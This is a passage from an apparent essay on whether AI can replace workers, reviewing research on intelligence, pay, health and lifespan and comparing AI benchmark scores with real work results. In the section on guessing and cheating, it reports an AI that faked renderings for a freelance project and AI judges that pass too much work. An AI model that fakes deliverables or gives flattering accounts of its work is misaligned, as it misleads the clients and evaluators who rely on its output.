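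Intelligence can affect income through education, in which case statisticians say that education mediates the effect. In an analysis in the Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income*, scoring one SD higher on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), part of the US military's entrance exam, went with 0.505 SD more income. Among people with the same test score, one SD more education went with 0.345 SD more income. The figures imply that one SD on the test went with about 0.69 SD more education, so the part of the effect that ran through education was 0.69 × 0.345, or 0.24 SD. The other 0.265 SD, slightly more than half, was the income difference that went with one SD on the test among people with equal education.

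In Germany, schooling seems to matter more. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) followed about 4,400 people first tested at about age 12. They reported their income and occupation when they started work and again at about 30 and nearly 40. For each outcome, the first row in the table below gives the standardised effect of childhood intelligence, allowing for the parents' education and occupation. The second gives the effect of parental background, allowing for intelligence. The third gives the effect of years of education, allowing for intelligence, parental background, grades and vocational qualifications.

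| Outcome | Predictor | Starting work | About 30 | Nearly 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Childhood intelligence | 0.21 | 0.21 | not significant |
| Income | Parental background | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Income | Years of education | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Occupational status | Childhood intelligence | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Occupational status | Parental background | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Occupational status | Years of education | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

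One standard deviation (SD) more childhood intelligence went with about 13% more income at the start of a career, or €200 a month on an average of €1,540. It also went with eight more points on a scale of occupational status, roughly the step from legal clerk to detective inspector. Once education was in the analysis, neither intelligence nor parental background had a significant effect of its own on income. Intelligence had its effect earlier, through education. One SD more intelligence went with 0.54 SD more years of education, more than twice the effect of parental background (0.24).

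Germany may be unusual. Its vocational system awards certificates for specific occupations, so German employers can rely on a certificate where British or American employers might use interviews and tests. The failure to find an effect of intelligence on income at 40 is also weak evidence that there is none, because only 2,687 people answered the last survey and monthly income depends on working hours as well as the rate of pay.

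Because schooling raises test scores, the economists Falch and Sandgren Massih, in *The Effect of Early Cognitive Ability on Earnings Over the Life-Cycle*, used tests taken at age 10, before children had made any choices about education. The children went to school in the Swedish city of Malmö, and the data covered their earnings from age 20 to 65. Most of the earnings gain from early ability came through the education people chose. Among people with equal schooling, the gain from ability grew over roughly the first 15 to 25 years of work and then stopped growing. It was highest for people with an academic education. One likely reason for the growth is that employers judge new recruits mainly by certificates and learn how able they are only by watching them work.

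An American study, *IQ, Academic Performance, Environment and Earnings*, related people's earnings at 35 and 53 to information about them from their last year of high school. IQ affected earnings at both ages, but by much less than *The Bell Curve* claimed. Analyses that left out family, friends or school performance badly overstated its effect. The study concluded that realistic improvements in school performance and education could make up for many disadvantages in ability or background.

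### Why mediation does not make ability idle

If ability raises pay by helping people get through university, that increase is part of ability's effect on pay. Comparing only people with the same education leaves it out and also biases the estimate of the remaining effect.

Suppose ability and persistence each come in three grades, 0, 1 and 2, and all nine combinations are equally common. Everyone earns €30,000, plus €10,000 for each point of ability or persistence. Across the whole population, an extra point of ability is worth €10,000. Suppose also that universities admit anyone with at least two points in total, and that a degree adds nothing to pay. Graduates with no ability points must have two for persistence, and earn €50,000. Those with one ability point have one or two for persistence, and average €55,000. Those with two ability points can have any amount of persistence, and average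 €60,000. Among graduates, a point of ability seems to be worth only €5,000, half its real value, because the less able graduates got in by being persistent. So a small effect of ability among people with equal schooling does not show that ability matters little.

Mediation does not show why employers pay graduates more. Schooling may teach skills that make people more productive, or a certificate may mainly signal to employers that someone was able and persistent enough to earn it. If it were only a signal, its value should fade as employers see people's work. In *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, the effect of education on occupational status grew from 0.39 at the start of a career to 0.55 at nearly 40. This counts against pure signalling, but it does not prove that schooling taught useful skills, because some well-paid occupations admit only people with the right certificate.

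### Personality in grades and test scores

School grades and achievement tests, which measure what people have learned, often predict success better than tests of pure reasoning. In *What grades and achievement tests measure*, Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues (2016) argue that this is because grades and achievement tests partly measure personality. They used data from a Dutch high school, a British cohort born in 1970 and two American datasets. At the Dutch school, pupils' scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices correlated at 0.38 with an achievement test but at only 0.11 with their grades, which were more closely related to personality.

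In the British cohort, a test of completing patterns at age 10 accounted for about 1% of the differences in wages at 38. Measures of personality, including self-esteem and antisocial behaviour, together accounted for more. An achievement test of language comprehension accounted for more than the pattern test and the personality measures combined. When Borghans and colleagues added the achievement test to the analysis, the pattern test lost about 60% of its predictive power, and when they added school grades instead, it lost nearly all of it.

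These results do not show that personality matters more than intelligence everywhere. One short test at age 10 is a rough measure of general ability, and Strenze's data imply a share of about 5%, not 1%. In one of the American surveys, IQ predicted wages better than personality did, although that survey had only two measures of personality. Edwards and DeYoung cite a 2022 article in which Zisman and Ganzach argue that others have greatly exaggerated the advantage of personality over intelligence. Borghans and colleagues say they make no causal claims.

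Their argument does affect how to read the American evidence on siblings and on mediation. The AFQT is an achievement test, yet Borghans and colleagues list 50 papers that treat it as a measure of intelligence. It correlated at 0.70 with the IQ scores in people's school records, so it overlaps heavily with IQ, but it also reflects what they learned at school and how hard they tried. Even scores on pure IQ tests depend partly on effort. Borghans and colleagues cite an experiment in which less conscientious men did better on IQ tests when offered a reward.

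### Interviews with Swedish conscripts

Lindqvist and Vestman (2009), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, used psychologists' ratings of personality. Most studies use questionnaires, in which people can easily flatter themselves. When military service was compulsory for Swedish men, each recruit took a cognitive test and then had an interview with a psychologist, who rated how well he would cope with service and ultimately with combat. Persistence, social skills and emotional stability earned a high rating. Lindqvist and Vestman call these traits non-cognitive ability, though they admit that such traits also involve thinking. They matched the test scores and ratings to the 2006 wages and benefits of 14,703 men, then aged about 32 to 41.

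Among men with the same education, experience and family background, a one-SD higher interview rating was associated with about 9% higher wages, and a one-SD higher cognitive test score with about 5%. When Lindqvist and Vestman left out the interview rating, their estimate of the effect of cognitive ability was more than 40% too large, because men who did well on one measure tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.39). The 5% is a low estimate of the total effect of cognitive ability because it excludes any pay men gain when ability helps them get more education. It is still well above zero, so Hauser's "little influence" seems too strong, at least for Sweden.

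The interview rating mattered most for avoiding unemployment and very low earnings. A rating one SD higher lowered a man's chance of receiving unemployment support by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for cognitive ability. It lowered his chance of being in the bottom tenth of earners by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for cognitive ability, which fell to only 0.2 once the analysis included the interview rating.

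Cognitive ability brought higher wages only in skilled occupations, and in skilled jobs below management its return was similar to that of the interview rating. Managers had slightly lower cognitive scores than other skilled workers but clearly higher interview ratings. In the published version of the study, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) also report that cognitive ability predicted wages among skilled workers, and earnings above the median, better than the interview rating did.

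### What employers would be buying from a machine

If employers pay people partly for credentials, persistence and social skill, a machine that reasons well does not necessarily provide everything they pay for. Credentials are probably the weakest obstacle to replacing workers with AI. Employers rely on certificates because a stranger's work is hard to judge in advance, but they can test an AI system on real tasks before buying it. A certificate protects a worker from replacement only where the law or a profession requires a person to hold one.

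Persistence and social skill are harder to do without, because they contribute to the work itself. In Sweden they were worth more than cognitive ability to unskilled workers and managers, and about as much to other skilled workers. The two kinds of ability also reinforced each other. According to the *Web Appendix*, an extra point on the cognitive test went with a larger rise in wages among men with high interview ratings than among men with low ones. If the same is true of AI agents, employers will gain less from better reasoning in an agent that gives up halfway through a task or works badly with colleagues.

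## Intelligence, health and length of life

Part of the first step of the replacement argument is that people with higher test scores are healthier and live longer. This link is better established than the link between test scores and job performance, because researchers have followed nearly whole populations from childhood to old age, and because a death, unlike a job rating, does not depend on a supervisor's opinion. The reasons for the link, however, are much less certain.

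### What a hazard ratio measures

Researchers usually report these findings as hazard ratios. A hazard is the death rate at a given time among people who are still alive, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 8 in every 1,000 high scorers aged 60 die in a year, compared with 10 in every 1,000 low scorers of the same age, the ratio is 0.8. High scorers then have a 20% lower risk of death, which does not mean that they live 20% longer. The usual method assumes that the ratio is the same at every age.

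In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 16 studies that tested people when they were young and recorded who died over periods of up to 69 years. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* (Yu, Haynie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found a 21% lower risk of death for each standard deviation (SD) of higher IQ in childhood, a hazard ratio of 0.79, and a 25% lower risk when IQ was tested in early adulthood. Hazard ratios multiply, so a childhood IQ two SDs higher gives 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62, a 38% lower risk.

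If the hazard ratio is constant, the chance that the higher scorer of two people outlives the other is 1 / (1 + hazard ratio). That is 56% for two people 15 IQ points apart and 62% for two people 30 points apart. The second figure is close to the one for job performance, where the higher scorer of two applicants 30 points apart has a 63% chance of being the better worker, on the lowest estimate of validity.

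Sánchez-Izquierdo, Fernández-Ballesteros and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence and life expectancy in late adulthood*, added six newer studies to Calvin's sixteen, for a total of 1.2 million people and 52,667 deaths. The combined ratio was 0.78. The link between intelligence and mortality was weaker in studies with longer follow-up, and the researchers conclude that intelligence helps people reach later middle age but matters less after that.

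### The Scottish children born in 1936

On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave a 45-minute intelligence test to 70,805 children born in 1936, about 94% of those at school. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, traced 66,616 of them, of whom 25,460 had died by 2015. Children who scored one standard deviation higher in IQ at age 11 had a 20% lower risk of death. About 65% of the children in the top fifth of scores lived to 79, compared with about 45% in the bottom fifth.

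Čukić and colleagues also divided the scores into tenths and found that, in both sexes, each tenth had a lower death rate than the one below it. Compared with the lowest tenth, the hazard ratio for men was 0.74 in the fifth tenth and 0.50 in the highest. For women it was 0.66 and 0.41. The death rate therefore fell proportionally at least as much from the middle to the top as from the bottom to the middle. The link was slightly stronger for deaths up to the age of 65 (0.76 per SD) than for later ones (0.79).

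Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, looked up the causes of death of almost the same group.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for one SD higher IQ at age 11 |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 |
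| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Suicide | 0.87 |
| Cancers not related to smoking | 0.96 |

The last two ratios are not clearly different from 1. The ratio for suicide is an average across both sexes. Men with higher scores had a lower risk (0.80), but women with higher scores did not.

Among young men, most of the survival benefit of higher intelligence is at the lower end of the scale. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Childhood socioeconomic status does not explain the IQ-mortality gradient*, studied 720,261 Norwegian men who took a military intelligence test at 18 or 19, marked from 1 to 9 with two points to an SD. Among the men born before 1976, those with the lowest mark had 2.3 times the death rate of men in the middle, and those with the highest mark had 0.64 times that rate. The death rate fell by 37%, 31%, 26% and 14% with each successive SD up the scale. The share of men who died by age 40 fell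 by 1.8 percentage points over the first SD but by only 0.2 over the last, because few men with high marks die that young.

### Illness in middle age

Der, Batty and Deary (2009), in *The association between IQ in adolescence and a range of health outcomes*, examined the health of 7,476 Americans at about age 40. The participants were 14 to 22 in 1979 and had taken the military's AFQT in their youth. A score one SD higher went with half the odds of describing one's health as only fair or poor. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if 20% of average scorers gave that answer, about 11% of people one SD higher would.

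Five of nine doctor-diagnosed conditions were less common among higher scorers: chronic lung disease, heart problems, high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis. After Der and colleagues allowed for the parents' social position, the differences in diabetes and heart problems were no longer statistically significant. Higher scorers were also less likely to report 15 of 33 everyday health problems, and more likely to report only a few, including high cholesterol. All these results rely on people's own reports. If higher scorers have more check-ups, doctors will find more of their health problems, and the study will understate their health advantage.

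*Multilevel multiverse meta-analysis indicates lower IQ as a risk factor* (Fries, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2025), the largest summary of research on IQ in youth and later illness, covers 49 studies and 2.9 million people, about ten men for every woman. People whose IQ was 15 points lower in youth had a 22% higher risk of later illness. The strongest link was with schizophrenia, for which the odds doubled, but low scores may be an early sign of that illness rather than a cause. IQ was not linked to cancer as a whole, perhaps because most types have little to do with behaviour.

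### Early disadvantage

Poverty, poor nutrition or illness in childhood could both lower test scores and shorten lives. A low score would then be a sign of a bad start rather than a cause of early death. Among 4,031 of the Scottish children, Calvin and colleagues adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school. This weakened the link between scores and death by 7% to 26%, depending on the cause of death. In *Do childhood socioeconomic circumstances moderate the association between childhood cognitive ability*, Iveson, Altschul and Deary (2020) adjusted for the father's social class in a sample of 5,318, and the hazard ratio rose only from 0.81 to 0.82.

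A father's occupation is a crude measure of a child's home, so Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, compared brothers and sisters. Their sample included 2,307 people from 728 Scottish families. An IQ one SD higher was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 0.76 in the whole sample and 0.79 within families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers. In the ordinary analysis, men with the lowest test score were 2.4 percentage points more likely to die by 40 than men with a middling score. Between brothers, the difference was 1.9 points. Some of this small drop probably comes from test error, which has a larger effect when close relatives are compared.

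Siblings can still have different early lives, for example if one was born prematurely or was young when the parents separated. Yu and colleagues had unusually detailed records of early life. Their American study recruited pregnant women between 1959 and 1966, tested the children at age 7 and recorded deaths until 2016, by which time 3,553 of the 49,853 children had died and the survivors were in their fifties. The hazard ratio for one SD of IQ was 0.75 before adjustment and 0.85 after adjustment for 12 kinds of childhood adversity, the family's social position and race, the mother's health and smoking, and complications at birth. These early circumstances accounted for about two fifths of the link, a larger share than in Scotland or Norway.

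The benefit also depended on the kind of childhood. Among children with little adversity, an IQ one SD higher was associated with a 23% lower risk of death. Among the 8,731 children who grew up with both poverty and separated parents, the reduction was only 4%, which could be due to chance. Two other groups, children with harsh or neglectful parents and children who had lost a close relative, were too small for a firm conclusion.

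Studies from Helsinki and the United States found that ability made more difference to people from better-off homes. One suggested reason is that people need money and opportunity to use their ability to look after themselves. Iveson, Altschul and Deary, who cite these studies, found no such pattern by father's class in Scotland, where the link was, if anything, strongest among the children of unskilled workers.

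### Healthier habits and better use of medical care

Higher scorers might live longer because they smoke and drink less, avoid accidents and follow medical advice. The causes of death fit this explanation. Childhood scores predicted deaths from smoking-related cancers but barely predicted deaths from other cancers, and smoking also contributes to the respiratory disease, heart disease and strokes at the top of the table. Falkstedt and Lager (2017), in *Higher IQ in childhood is linked to a longer life*, took this as a sign that the link arises through risk factors such as smoking.

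The Scottish survey did not record who smoked, so Calvin and colleagues used a second Scottish group of about the same age, who took intelligence tests in middle age. Adjusting for smoking weakened the link between intelligence and death by 12% to 27% for most causes, by 40% for smoking-related cancers and by 50% for lung cancer. These figures probably understate the role of smoking, because asking people once whether they smoke is a poor measure of how much they have smoked over their lives. In a study of British civil servants that Calvin and colleagues cite, habits measured four times explained far more of the differences in death rates between social classes than habits measured once.

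More intelligent people tend to have healthier habits even before they have jobs or incomes of their own. *Childhood IQ and adolescent health behavior* (Jürges and Khanam, 2025) compared Australian children's reasoning scores at ages 6 to 10 with their behaviour at 16 or 17, including substance use, unsafe driving, diet, brushing teeth and sleep. Higher scorers took fewer risks and had better habits, even after the study adjusted for family background, the parents' own health habits and the child's non-cognitive traits. Personality also does not seem to explain why more intelligent people live longer. In a subsample of the Scottish survey, dependability in adolescence predicted survival too, but it did not account for the link between intelligence and survival.

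Reasoning may help most in managing a chronic illness. Diabetes, for example, requires daily decisions about food and medicine. *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes* followed 2.3 million Israelis who took a test before military service. Before adjustment, the lowest-scoring fifth had 1.8 times the death rate of the highest-scoring fifth, but 7 times the rate of deaths related to diabetes. Adjusting for body weight, education and other factors reduced these ratios, and only 457 deaths were related to diabetes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Fries and colleagues found some evidence that the link between scores and illness is weaker in countries with better healthcare, but only in the studies that reported odds ratios. One possible explanation is that good health services do some of what patients would otherwise have to do for themselves.

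### Safer and better-paid work

Many of the Scottish children left school for mines, shipyards and factories, where dust and fumes damaged their lungs. Higher scorers tend to get higher-status jobs, so they may have lived longer partly because they avoided these workplaces. Der and colleagues suggest that heavy manual work could also explain why lower scorers had more arthritis and leg pain at 40.

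In their second Scottish group, Calvin and colleagues found that adjusting for both smoking and adult social position weakened the link between intelligence and mortality by 16% to 58%, depending on the cause of death, and by about a third for respiratory disease. Bratsberg and Rogeberg report that the link disappeared in the three studies from Calvin's meta-analysis that adjusted for both adult social position and participants' own education.

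Ability may still matter, because a good job may be one way it protects health, just as schooling is one way it raises pay. Education and occupation also reflect ability, so including them can shrink the estimate even if neither affects health.

Dangerous work is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the link between low scores and early death. Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared deaths before 30 with deaths after 40. About two thirds of the earlier deaths had violent causes, such as accidents, overdoses and suicide, while the later deaths were mostly from disease. Low scores raised the risk by a similar amount at both ages. The link was also about as strong among men born between 1976 and 1990, who grew up in a richer Norway, as among older men.

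### A generally sounder body

A high intelligence score may also be partly a sign of a well-functioning body. Under what Čukić and colleagues call the system-integrity hypothesis, whatever makes a brain efficient also makes the heart, lungs and other organs more resilient. Intelligence would then be associated with a longer life without causing it.

Reaction time depends very little on knowledge or reasoning, yet *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* found that it predicts deaths from the major causes about as well as IQ does. That is hard to explain if more intelligent people live longer only because they make better decisions. But reaction time also measures how well the brain works, and Čukić and colleagues note that a measure less dependent on mental function would be a better test.

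*The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic* (Arden, Luciano and colleagues, 2015) combined data on about 1,400 pairs of twins from the United States, Sweden and Denmark. Across all the twins, intelligence and lifespan correlated at only 0.12. Among fraternal twins, a twin who scored one SD higher than the other lived 0.25 SD longer on average. Among identical twins the difference was 0.04 SD, which could easily be chance. Arden and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan.

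If ability itself lengthened life, the identical twin with the higher score should tend to live longer. Studies have found almost no such difference, which is the best evidence against a causal effect, but this evidence has serious weaknesses. The Danish twins, the largest group, had all reached 70 before they joined the study and took the tests at an average age of 76, when a low score may be a symptom of failing health. In the American group, tested as young men, the higher scorer was no more likely to outlive his twin, even among fraternal pairs. Test error would also hide part of any real effect.

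Genetic influence would not prove the system-integrity hypothesis either, since genes could affect lifespan through choices and income. Deary, Harris and Hill (2019), in *What genome-wide association studies reveal*, reviewed research that compares people's DNA directly. They report that many of the genetic variants associated with intelligence are also associated with health, but that the overlap is modest and the causes are still poorly understood.

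### Who gets the benefit

The evidence on habits and medical care is the most useful for the replacement argument. People give up smoking, drive safely and manage diabetes outside school and work, usually without a supervisor. Higher ability seems to help with these tasks, though nobody knows how much of the longer lives of more able people comes from better decisions and how much from better underlying health or a better start in life. If ability helps with such varied problems, it is more plausible that it also helps in many kinds of work.

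The health benefits of higher intelligence go almost entirely to the person who has it. Someone who stops smoking at 40 may gain years of life, while their employer perhaps avoids a few days of sick leave. An employer choosing between a person and an AI agent will compare the work each can do and what each costs, so evidence about who lives longest is of little use in that choice.

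## Whether a machine's test scores predict how well it works

The third step of the replacement argument is that more capable AI systems should do better work, since more capable people do. AI systems now outscore most people on many tests. But an employer can infer less from a machine's high score than from a person's, because the machine may lack abilities that usually accompany a high score in people.

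### What comes with a high score in a person

People who do well on a timed test of swapping symbols for digits tend to be better workers, even though no job consists of that task. The test predicts performance because mental abilities are correlated in people. Someone who is fast at the task probably also reasons well and learns quickly, and the employer benefits from these abilities without having tested them.

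A machine's abilities need not go together as a person's tend to. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than anyone alive. In a person, such skill would suggest good reasoning in general, but a calculator can do little else. Psychologists measured how well hiring tests predict job performance among human workers, so their figures do not apply to a calculator. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have far broader abilities, and how well their test scores predict their work depends on how many other skills come with high scores.

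Hiring tests also leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, because such tasks do not help an employer choose between applicants. An employer can assume that a high-scoring graduate can copy a document from one program to another, but in early 2026 this was not safe to assume about AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anson Ho, who works at the research group, asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform. One agent resorted to scrolling down the page and reading it screenshot by screenshot. Another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

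AI developers can also train a system on the kinds of question a test contains. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A score raised by coaching is a poorer guide to how well the system does things the test leaves out.

### Language models on hiring tests

In *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) gave two of OpenAI's models commercial tests that employers use to screen applicants, mainly recent graduates. In the verbal test, the models read a passage and decided whether a statement about it was true. In the quantitative test, they completed a series of numbers. GPT-4 beat more than 90% of people on the verbal test, and the older GPT-3.5 beat about 60%. Both did extremely poorly on the number series,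 whether they chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

A human applicant who does well on a verbal test will rarely do very badly on a number series test. If the two tests correlate at 0.5 in people, someone at the 90th percentile on the verbal test will on average be at about the 74th on the number series, and has only about a 1% chance of being in the bottom tenth.

Hickman and colleagues also doubted some of the high exam scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, which included its score on the American bar exam for lawyers. OpenAI had often used old or practice versions of the exams, so the model might have seen the questions in training.

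Both models are long obsolete, and newer ones no longer have trouble with numbers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solves 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Hickman and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the best language models might already be close to the limit of what more data and larger networks could achieve, but this was wrong. Their finding that abilities are uneven has held up better, although newer models are weak in different areas.

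### Whether AI systems have a general factor

The general factor found in people, g, does not apply to machines, but AI systems might have a general factor of their own. Researchers can look for one by collecting many models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, and analysing the correlations as psychologists do with people's scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two such studies. Ilic and colleagues found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). Ruan and colleagues linked similar underlying abilities to the amount of computing used to train each model, which suggests that models' scores go together because more training improves a model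 at most things at once.

Even with a perfect general factor among AI models, the best model could still be poor at some tasks. Suppose three models score 70, 100 and 130 on a verbal test and 40, 55 and 70 on a number test, both on the IQ scale. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. But the best model does better than 98% of people on the verbal test and worse than 98% of them on the number test. The general factor ranks the models but doesn't measure how any of them compares with people on a given task. In Hickman's study, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both tests but was still extremely poor at number series.

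This problem hardly arises among people. Test makers set the average person's score at 100 on every test, so someone with a high g is likely to score above 100 on most of them.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On mathematics alone Astra has 170, a record at the time. On software engineering it has 164, behind Fable's 167. Models with similar overall scores can therefore have different strengths, and small gaps in the index mean little. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The next version, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 in November 2026, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),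 in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's abilities separately instead of giving it one overall score. They wrote a scale for each of many demands a question can make, such as verbal comprehension, attention or knowledge of a subject, and had a language model rate every benchmark question on every scale. From these ratings and the tested model's right and wrong answers, they worked out the level of each demand that the tested model can handle, which they call its ability profile. They also trained programs to predict from a new question's ratings whether the tested model would answer it correctly.

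Some of the scales rate the question's length, how easy its answer is to guess, and how unusual it is, rather than any ability it requires. How unusual a question is matters because a model may do well on a familiar kind of question if it was trained on many like it. The ratings also showed that benchmarks often test abilities their makers did not intend to test.

The method predicts success on questions the model has never attempted, which the studies of general factors could not do. This is encouraging for step 3 because it means a machine's abilities are regular enough to carry over from one test to another. But benchmark questions have answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and much paid work does not.

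### Test results and finished work

OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to test models on tasks closer to paid work. Hundreds of experts helped assemble realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs in the US economy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on these tasks by February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better.

Ho compared this result with three tasks from real work at Epoch. One was moving the article to Substack, which the agents failed to do. Another was rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. Anthropic's coding agent quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. The third was writing an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's article still contained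 so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. Ho thinks these results differ from GDPval's because a benchmark must be quick to run and mark, which restricts it to tidy tasks with clear endings.

Other tests of professional work have given much lower results than GDPval. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave eight models 480 tasks that would each take an experienced professional one to two hours. The agents worked with the files and software a person would have used, and the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* described AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be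 found only by combining several sources. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested frontier models in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and the best scored 12%.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied past projects, and the researchers kept 240. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, videos, data analysis and web apps. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

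At the launch in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 raised the best result to 15.8% less than a year later. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported Anthropic's comparison of newer models, in which Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of projects, Claude Opus 5.5 on about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 20.8%.

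Epoch has since turned Ho's experiment into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

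Epoch repeated the test in November with the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

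| Test | Work tested | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Realistic tasks from many US jobs | By February 2026 | Level with experts |
| APEX-Agents | 480 professional tasks of one to two hours | January 2026 | 24.0% of tasks completed |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office tasks | Mid-2026 | 3% of tasks fully solved |
| GDPx | Expert tasks in high-value fields | November 2026 | 12% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | November 2026 | 41.3% of projects accepted |
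| Epoch's own work | 11 tasks that Epoch staff do | November 2026 | 82% of criteria met, no task up to standard |

The results differ so much partly because the tests are from different months and involve different work, and partly because the tests count success differently. Suppose a client rejects a project if any one of its 20 requirements is missing. If an agent meets each requirement with a probability of 85%, and failures are independent, it will complete 0.85²⁰, or 4%, of such projects. At 95% it will complete 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Real failures tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how an agent can meet most of the requirements and still finish few projects. They also show how a modest gain in reliability can produce a jump like the one on the Remote Labor Index.

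AI does better when it is judged by a lower standard. Researchers at MIT tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based job tasks and had workers judge the output. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) reports that most of the time AI is still just "minimally sufficient". That may be enough for an internal memo but not for work that a client has paid for.

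The tasks that are hard for AI also differ from those that are hard for people. In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI as well, so METR, a research organisation, can measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete about half the time. Epoch AI reported in February that the horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human working time rose. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. An employer therefore cannot assume that an AI agent that did a hard task well will manage an easier one.

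### Guessing, cheating and self-assessment

Some qualities that employers want do not show up in a test score, in machines or in people. One is admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and so have the same score. The first guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 30 and says it does not know the rest, so more than a fifth of the answers it gives are false. The second guesses wrongly on only one and says it does not know the other 29, so fewer than 2% of its answers are false. The second model is much more useful to anyone who cannot check the answers.

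Test scores also don't measure honesty. In one project from the Remote Labor Index, a client wanted a bathroom floor plan and photorealistic images of the room, made from a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had faked it with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the image would have been satisfied.

AI systems are also poor judges of such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its pass rate matched theirs on older models. But the judge passed far too many projects by two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Like the agents it was judging, it could not reliably open and inspect projects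 in professional software. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

In one respect, these faults matter more in a machine than in a person. When a firm hires a hundred people who scored well, their weaknesses differ and the good hires make up for the bad ones, but a hundred copies of one model all have the same tendency to guess or cheat. However, the firm has to discover the problem only once, and the developer can correct it in every copy.

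### How fast the gap is closing

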